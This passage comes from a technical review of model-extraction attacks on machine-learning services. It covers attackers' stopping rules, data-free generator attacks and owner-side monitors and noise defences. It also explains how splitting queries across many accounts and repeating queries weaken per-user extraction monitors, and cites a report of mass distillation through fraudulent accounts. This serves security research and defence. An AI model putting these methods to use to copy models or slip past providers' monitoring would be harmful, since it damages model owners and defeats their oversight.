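A change rule can tolerate a biased measurement if the bias stays constant, but in these experiments the bias changed. With generated images, validation agreement was 22.80 points too high at 1,000 queries and 12.02 too high at 45,000. With CINIC-10, it was 2.48 points too low at first and 11.81 too low at the end.

The two measurements can move in opposite directions. For the ResNet-34 target that started from ImageNet weights, validation agreement on generated images rose from 96.46% at 5,000 queries to 97.10% at 20,000, while agreement on real images fell from 72.14% to 69.16%. Agreement on real images then recovered to 74.00% at 45,000 queries. An attacker who saw only the validation score would have missed this dip, though some of it may be chance variation in training or in the choice of images.

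Oliynyk and colleagues attribute the inflated scores to images that were too simple. After 1,000 queries, every surrogate trained on generated images correctly labelled more than 93% of the generated validation images.

The study measured validation scores and did not test an entropy rule, so we can only infer how such a rule would behave. A surrogate that already labels nearly all generated images correctly is probably confident about most of them, so its entropy may not fall much further. An entropy rule could then stop the attack while the surrogate was still learning to recognise real photographs. But the surrogate's entropy might continue to fall after its labels stopped changing.

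The results are even less informative about rules that compare successive predictions. Two surrogates can each agree with the target on 97.10% of inputs and still disagree with each other on up to 5.8%. With ten equally common classes, the stabilising-predictions rule allows only about 0.9% disagreement. Oliynyk and colleagues would have needed to compare the surrogates directly to show when that rule would stop.

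An attacker with 300 random real images from the target's domain could detect a large mismatch. At 66% agreement, the margin of error is about ±5 points, which is small enough to expose an estimate that is 12 to 23 points too high but too large to detect most of the smaller gains between budgets. The attacker could therefore use these images to decide whether the pool is suitable, but would need many more to decide exactly when to stop.

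If the attacker has more than a few hundred real images, training on them may help more than any stopping rule. Against all three targets, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images produced a better surrogate than 45,000 generated images, with agreement of 81.31% compared with 78.78% for SimpleNet. Even 5,000 CINIC-10 images did better than the 45,000 generated ones. A plateau on generated images can therefore be a reason to look for different data instead of ending the attack.

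### Attacks that generate their own queries

*Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) also found that an unsuitable pool can severely limit the surrogate. The target was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5% accuracy. The surrogate reached 93.5% with images from CIFAR-100, a dataset from the same original collection, but at most 66.6% with photographs of house numbers and 37.2% with handwritten digits. When the target itself classified house numbers, even completely random inputs gave the surrogate over 84% accuracy. The paper suggests that a poor pool did less harm in this case because the task was simpler.

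Their alternative does without a pool. A second network, the generator, turns random noise into images, and the attack alternates between two steps:

1. The attacker adjusts the generator to produce images on which the surrogate and target disagree more.
2. The attacker queries new images from the generator and trains the surrogate to match the target's answers.

The target returns class probabilities, from which the attacker estimates its raw class scores. If $v_i$ and $s_i$ are the target's and surrogate's scores for class $i$, their disagreement on an image $x$ is

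$$L(x) = \sum_i |v_i - s_i|.$$

To adjust the generator, the attacker needs to know how $L$ changes with the image, but cannot see inside the target to calculate this. They estimate the slope in a random direction $u$ by shifting the image slightly and querying again:

$$\frac{L(x+\epsilon u) - L(x)}{\epsilon}.$$

Each direction requires an extra query that improves the generator instead of training the surrogate, which makes the attack expensive. Truong and colleagues used 2 million queries to reach 99% of the target's accuracy on house numbers and 20 million to reach 92% on CIFAR-10. At Amazon's 2019 price, these attacks would have cost $200 and $2,000. The attack has no data pool to exhaust, and the algorithm stops only when it reaches the query budget.

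Other attacks of this kind also used millions of queries. In the CIFAR-10 results that Oliynyk and colleagues collected, one attack reached 88.10% accuracy with 20 million queries and 89.90% with 30 million. The last 10 million queries would have cost 1,000 dollars for a gain of 1.8 points, worth 18 dollars at the 10 dollars per point used in the earlier cost example. An attacker who waits for complete convergence could therefore spend far more than the remaining improvement is worth.

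The disagreement $L$ is an unreliable stopping signal, although the attacker already has the target's answers needed to compute it. Training the surrogate lowers $L$ and training the generator raises it, so it can stay level while both networks are still improving. $L$ also depends on how the generator works. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* that many generators produce images the surrogate classifies with high confidence. The target often gives these images the same label, so the surrogate learns little from the answers. The two models can still disagree on real images even when they agree on the generated ones.

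Pei and colleagues instead train the generator to produce varied images close to the surrogate's class boundaries, where the surrogate and target are more likely to disagree. A high disagreement rate on these images does not mean the surrogate is poor overall. An attacker could make the rates comparable between rounds by reusing a fixed set of generated images and the target's answers to them, but the images might still not resemble the target's domain.

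These attacks can also make little progress at the start. *DiMEx*, a 2026 paper on a more efficient attack, calls this a "cold start", because a generator that begins with noise wastes many early queries. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested five earlier attacks with 5,000 queries against a CIFAR-10 target that returned only labels. The surrogates were between 10.51% and 12.57% accurate, when guessing among the ten classes would give about 10%. An attacker who stopped when accuracy stayed level might quit before the surrogate had learned anything. A stopping rule for this kind of attack therefore needs a minimum number of queries, but nobody has established what that number should be.

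Continuing for longer can also make the surrogate worse. The evidence comes from data-free distillation, in which someone trains a small model to imitate a larger one without the original data. In an example from *Robust and Resource-Efficient Data-Free Knowledge Distillation by Generative Pseudo Replay* (Binici, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2022), the small model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked after 8 of 100 training rounds and then declined. The generator that produced its training images had begun making different ones, and the small model forgot what it had learned from the earlier images. Someone training the model without validation data could not have found the peak, so the final accuracy would have depended on an arbitrary stopping point.

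Binici and colleagues also point out that existing studies used real validation data to find the peak accuracy and reported that figure. Such results overstate what someone without that data can expect. Shin and Choi (2024), in *Teacher as a Lenient Expert*, found that data-free distillation sometimes failed completely even when the larger model was well trained. Unlike a model-stealing attacker, someone using data-free distillation can usually inspect the larger model's internals, but both have the same difficulty noticing a decline in accuracy.

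Retraining the surrogate on earlier images reduces forgetting. Binici and colleagues train another generator to recreate those images, and Pei and colleagues store every query with its answer. ActiveThief avoids the problem by training on all the answers collected so far in every round. If the surrogate no longer gets worse, stopping late only wastes queries.

The number of queries needed can still vary greatly between runs. *Effect of parameter tuning on reducing the number of queries*, a bachelor's dissertation by van Veen (2022), modified the algorithm of Truong and colleagues to stop at a chosen accuracy. This stopping rule requires labelled test data. On handwritten digits, repeated attacks with identical settings took between 7 and 21 training rounds to reach 95% accuracy, a threefold difference in queries. A fixed budget based on one successful run could therefore be far too small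 for the next.

### Smaller budgets with generated images

Recent attacks use far fewer queries, but some of their surrogates are much less accurate. Pei and colleagues used 30,000 queries against a CIFAR-10 target that returned only labels, and their surrogate reached 43.86% accuracy. The best earlier attack they tested reached 39.45% with 50,000 queries. Their surrogate for handwritten digits reached 80.24% with 5,000 queries. *DiMEx* assumes a typical limit of fewer than 100,000 queries.

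Shi and colleagues greatly reduce the early waste by using an existing image generator. They give it prompts such as "a photo of a" followed by a class name, and train the surrogate on the resulting images before querying the target. On CIFAR-10, where the target's accuracy was about 93%, this surrogate reached 80.6% before any queries. It reached 81.51% after 5,000 queries in their main comparison and 87.86% after 200,000 in a longer test. Most of the surrogate's accuracy came from the image generator and the first queries added little, so an attacker who watched only the first few thousand queries might conclude that it had converged, even though the much larger budget added about 6 points more.

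Oliynyk and colleagues also generate their images before querying. This again gives the attacker a pool, which they can keep enlarging without making queries. With active learning and 10,000 queries, their surrogates reached 75.61% to 78.55% agreement with the three CIFAR-10 targets. An attacker could apply an ordinary stopping rule to this pool, but it could still produce an overestimate like the one with SimpleNet.

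Their attack on the ResNet-34 that started from random weights shows that such a rule would miss the improvement available from querying real images. With active learning, agreement on real test images was 78.55% after 10,000 queries and 78.79% after 20,000. Querying all 45,000 generated images without active learning gave 77.28%. More queries from this pool brought almost no improvement, so stopping at 10,000 would have been sensible. Yet the same type of surrogate reached 93.40% agreement when the attacker queried 45,000 CIFAR-10 images instead.

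## What the model's owner can measure

The target model's owner has most of what an attacker lacks for judging convergence. The owner can query the target at almost no cost and has labelled test data from the domain it was built for. An owner who logs queries also knows every answer each customer has received. The owner could therefore train a surrogate on one customer's answers, measure its agreement with the target on suitable inputs, and see when that agreement levels off as more queries arrive.

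The owner cannot see the attacker's surrogate, so they have to guess how the attacker trains it. A wrong guess can make them misjudge its accuracy by a wide margin, because MixMatch raised the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 surrogate by almost 35 points with the same 250 answers.

### The extraction monitor

Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, designed a monitor that a cloud provider could run for model owners. The owner supplies a validation set $S$ and a warning threshold. The monitor trains a decision tree on one user's queries and answers, and then measures how well the tree's leaves (the end points into which it sorts inputs) separate the classes in $S$. This is the tree's information gain:

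$$IG(S,T) = H(S) - \sum_{l} \frac{|S_l|}{|S|}\,H(S_l).$$

Here $H(S)$ is the entropy of the class shares in $S$, and $S_l$ is the part of $S$ that reaches leaf $l$. The monitor divides the gain of the user's tree $T_u$ by the gain of the owner's tree $T_O$:

$$\text{extraction status} = 100 \times \frac{IG(S,T_u)}{IG(S,T_O)}.$$

It warns the owner when this figure exceeds the threshold.

Suppose 50 of the 100 loans in the validation set were repaid, so $H(S)$ is 0.693 nats. Each tree in the table has two leaves with 50 loans each.

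| Tree | Majority and minority in each leaf | Information gain | Extraction status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's | 45 and 5 | 0.368 | 100% |
| User's, early | 35 and 15 | 0.082 | 22% |
| User's, later | 40 and 10 | 0.193 | 52% |

With a threshold of 50%, the owner would get a warning at the later point. The early tree's status is only 22%, even though its 70% accuracy is halfway between guessing (50%) and the owner's tree (90%), because the status is not a share of the target's accuracy.

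The formula also allows a status above 100%. If the user's tree had so many leaves that each held a single loan, its gain would be 0.693 nats and its status 188%, however poorly it classified new loans. This is more likely with a small validation set. Kesarwani and colleagues used 5–10% of each dataset for validation. Their smallest dataset was a survey of 412 people about steak, so its validation set had between 21 and 41 people in five classes. They suggest that the owner first train a tree on the validation set and check how much of the training set's entropy the tree removes. If it removes little, the owner has little reason to trust the monitor's estimates.

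Several users may pool the answers they receive. Checking every group of five among 1,000 users would require building about 8 trillion trees, so the monitor builds the group greedily, each time adding the user whose queries raise the information gain most. This requires 4,990 trees, but it may miss the group with the highest information gain.

### How close the estimates come

Kesarwani and colleagues tested the monitor on four decision trees hosted by BigML, a prediction service. One simulated attacker sent random queries, and a second used an attack designed for decision trees, which recovers the rules of one leaf at a time. The monitor's early estimates for the second attacker were too high, because the monitor's tree learned from every answer while the attacker used the answers only to work out individual leaves. The estimates became more accurate as the attacker sent more queries.

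Their second method measures coverage of the input space without training a tree. For each leaf of the owner's tree, it records the lowest and highest values the user has queried for each feature. These limits form a box inside the leaf. The status is the share of each class's volume that the boxes fill, weighted by how common the class is. In the experiments, this status followed the copy's real agreement more closely, but the method works only for continuous features. The status can also be too high or too low. Two queries at opposite corners of a leaf count as covering all of it, while queries that span 90% of the range of each of 20 features count as covering only 12%.

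When ten users attacked at once and each had made 1,000 queries, the coverage method put the most informed user at 28%, the best group of three at 51% and the best group of five at 69%. The percentage grows more slowly than the group size because the users' queries overlap.

In these tests, the monitor and the target were both decision trees. A later version with the same title, by Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2018), also covered neural networks. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020) tried the tree-based estimate on a spam filter that used logistic regression. It compared that estimate with its own, which correlates each query and answer with the training data and subtracts what earlier queries revealed.

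| Queries | Copy's agreement with the target | Tree-based estimate | Estimate by Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 800 | 69.90% | 29.47% | 60.74% |
| About 1,700 | 89.94% | 60.04% | 82.38% |

An owner with a threshold of 60% would have received the tree-based warning when the copy already agreed with the target on 90% of emails. Yan and colleagues conclude that their estimate is more accurate, but agreement and extraction status are not fully comparable. With two classes, random guesses agree with the target about half the time, whereas extraction status starts at zero. If 50% agreement counts as zero progress, the copy had made 40% and then 80% of the possible progress. By that measure, the tree-based estimate was 10 and then 20 points too low, while the newer one was 21 and then 2 points too high.

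### The price of randomised answers

An owner who receives a warning can close the account or make the model's answers less useful. The simplest way to make them less useful is to return a wrong label with a fixed probability, whatever the input. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call this data-independent randomisation. Without a defence, extracting most halfspaces cost them at most $0.09 in queries at Amazon's price. On the 64-feature digits data, they needed 900 queries to reach a geometric error of 0.0001. When the target flipped 40% of its labels, they needed 36,546 queries, or $3.65, to reach the same error.

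The two figures come from different algorithms, so the factor of 40 doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. The second attack used dimension coupling, which needs at most 1,512 queries for this error if all answers are truthful. The noise therefore multiplied its queries by at least 24. Information theory would suggest an increase of this size, because a label that is wrong 40% of the time carries at most 0.029 bits, about a thirty-fourth as much as a truthful one.

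Chandrasekaran and colleagues also prove that fixed noise cannot prevent extraction as long as each answer is right more than half the time, because an attacker can repeat every query and take the majority label. This result matters less when the number of queries is limited. In *CREDIT*, a 2026 paper on proving ownership of stolen models, a surrogate trained with a fixed number of queries was 73.03% accurate when the attacker sent each query once, 51.25% when they sent each one twice and 28.33% when they sent each one four times.

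Noise that depends on the input is harder to overcome. In one defence, the server draws a slightly different halfspace for each query, so labels near the border between the classes are nearly random. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried two query-synthesis algorithms against it, and both failed. Averaging the answers to random queries still worked, but reaching an error of about 0.001 took roughly 10 million queries, or 1,000 dollars.

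### Noise tied to extraction status

Fixed noise affects a new customer as much as one who has nearly copied the model. Yan and colleagues instead proposed increasing the noise as estimated extraction rises. They use differential privacy, a framework in which a number $\epsilon$ sets the noise and a smaller $\epsilon$ means more of it. If $L_i$ is the information leaked before query $i$ and $L_t$ is the most the owner will tolerate, then

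$$\epsilon_i = \sqrt{p\,(L_t - L_i)},$$

where the owner's total allowance of $\epsilon$ determines the constant $p$. The next table applies the paper's example curve to a mechanism for two-class models that flips labels near the border between the classes.

| Share of the limit leaked | $\epsilon_i$ | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 16% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 21% |
| 90% | 0.32 | 30% |
| 99% | 0.10 | 39% |
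| 100% | 0 | 50% |

The full algorithm also recalculates $p$ as queries use up the allowance, so its noise rises faster than this. In the experiments, it held the copies' accuracy between 50% and 60%.

This protection also makes the target's answers less accurate for honest customers. After 20,000 queries, the accuracy of those answers ranged from about 84% to 96%, depending on the allowance. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the method slows extraction without ruling it out, and that it works less well for models with many features. An owner also can't easily choose the amount of noise that will hold a copy to a particular accuracy. *Caliber* (2026) points out that the relation between noise and the copy's accuracy depends on the model's architecture, so the owner has to set the noise separately for each model.

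### What noisy answers do to stopping signals

No published experiment seems to have tested the attacker's stopping rules against noisy answers, so this part is inferred from how each signal works. Unless stated otherwise, the examples assume two equally common classes and a target that flips 40% of its labels at random.

A **proven query count** fails if the attacker wrongly assumes the answers are truthful. Suppose that in the earlier binary search for a threshold of 0.3, the first answer, at 0.5, is false and the rest are true. The attacker then searches between 0.5 and 1, and after ten queries has an interval shorter than 0.001 just above 0.5. The attacker believes the error is below 0.0005, but it is about 0.2.

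With noise, the **weight-stability rule** would probably stop the attack later and still leave a worse copy. In the averaging attack on 64 features, noise makes both the steps and the error about five times as large after the same number of queries. The steps therefore shrink to 0.001 after 50,000 queries instead of 10,000, and the remaining error is then about 0.22 instead of 0.1.

**Entropy** can fall much less when the target flips labels. If the target flips a label 40% of the time, the best possible prediction is (0.6, 0.4), which has an entropy of 0.673 nats, and the maximum for two classes is 0.693. A level rule with a low threshold would never stop the attack. A change rule with α = 0.05, the top of Psathas's recommended range, could stop it at the first comparison, because entropy can fall by only 0.02 nats in total. Both results assume well-calibrated probabilities. A neural network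 that memorises the false labels may become confident anyway, and its entropy would then fall without the copy improving.

Rules that compare successive predictions will probably stop later, because random errors keep shifting the surrogate's labels. If the false answers follow a learnable pattern, the surrogate's predictions may settle on that pattern, and the rule would stop without delay even though the surrogate is wrong.

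**Test queries** become far less informative. If true agreement is $a$ and the target flips labels with probability $\rho$, the attacker measures

$$\rho + (1-2\rho)\,a.$$

If 40% of a two-class model's answers are flipped at random, a perfect copy agrees with only 60% of them, and a true gain of 10 percentage points in agreement appears as a gain of 2. Measuring a true agreement of 90% to within one percentage point, at 95% confidence, would then take about 234,000 test queries instead of 3,460.

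If the owner adds more noise to the answers as extraction status rises, any of these signals could become harder to interpret. If the surrogate stops improving because the answers have become useless, its accuracy has reached a real plateau, and the attacker is right to stop paying for queries. But the owner's noise caused the plateau, and truthful answers to inputs from the same pool might still have improved the surrogate. Entropy might even rise as the labels become noisier, and a large rise would keep the attack going under Psathas's equation.

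### Later monitors

Few newer defences estimate how far an attack has progressed. *QUEEN* (2024) comes close by adding up how revealing a user's queries are for each class. It returns false confidence scores once the queries for a class could support a copy. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) makes users solve a computing puzzle before each answer, and the puzzle takes longer as the estimated leakage grows. An attacker who weighs the gain from each batch of queries against the computing time it requires would then have reason to stop earlier.

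*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023) measures coverage for encoders, which turn an input into a list of numbers. It divides the space of possible outputs into buckets and counts how many a user's queries have reached. The result depends heavily on the number of buckets. With 256 buckets, about 50,000 ImageNet queries reached them all, but with 16,384, ImageNet queries never reached more than 40%. The defence uses 4,096 as a compromise, so even 100% coverage would not show that a copy had converged.

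Most recent monitors only detect extraction. *D-ADD* (2025) scores accounts by how far their queries lie from the training data and gives suspects random labels. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) looks for extraction queries in traffic that may mix several users. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) monitors real chat traffic for coordinated topic shifts. It separately measures each simulated campaign's yield by training a small student model on the answers.

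An owner can measure extraction most directly by training a student model, but researchers have mainly done this offline to evaluate defences. *DistillGuard* (2026) trains students on altered answers and tests them on held-out benchmarks. Liu and colleagues similarly compare fresh surrogates trained on clean and protected answers. An owner could train and test a student on a suspicious customer's log in the same way, though each measurement would be expensive for a language model.

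A less demanding option is to simulate attacks in advance and forecast an attacker's progress from the number of queries. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* fits curves for this purpose on seven datasets. Reducing disagreement from 10% to 2% takes 25 times as many queries under the square-root law described earlier, but only about 4 times as many at the rate fitted to one of the datasets. The owner would therefore have to fit the curve to their own target, and the forecast would still assume a particular kind of surrogate.

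Any estimate for a single user can also miss most of an attack that is spread across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three AI laboratories made over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each. The greedy method of Kesarwani and colleagues would have to train over two billion trees to find a group of that size among 100,000 customers.

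*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not require identifying the group of accounts. It links the randomness behind a generative model's answers across accounts, so similar queries from different accounts tend to produce related answers. Each account on its own still receives answers of the usual quality and variety. In the simplest version, which ignores the content of the queries, 50 accounts with 100 answers each would collect only 100 different answers. An attacker who counted all 5,000 towards a fixed budget would stop with far less training data than planned.
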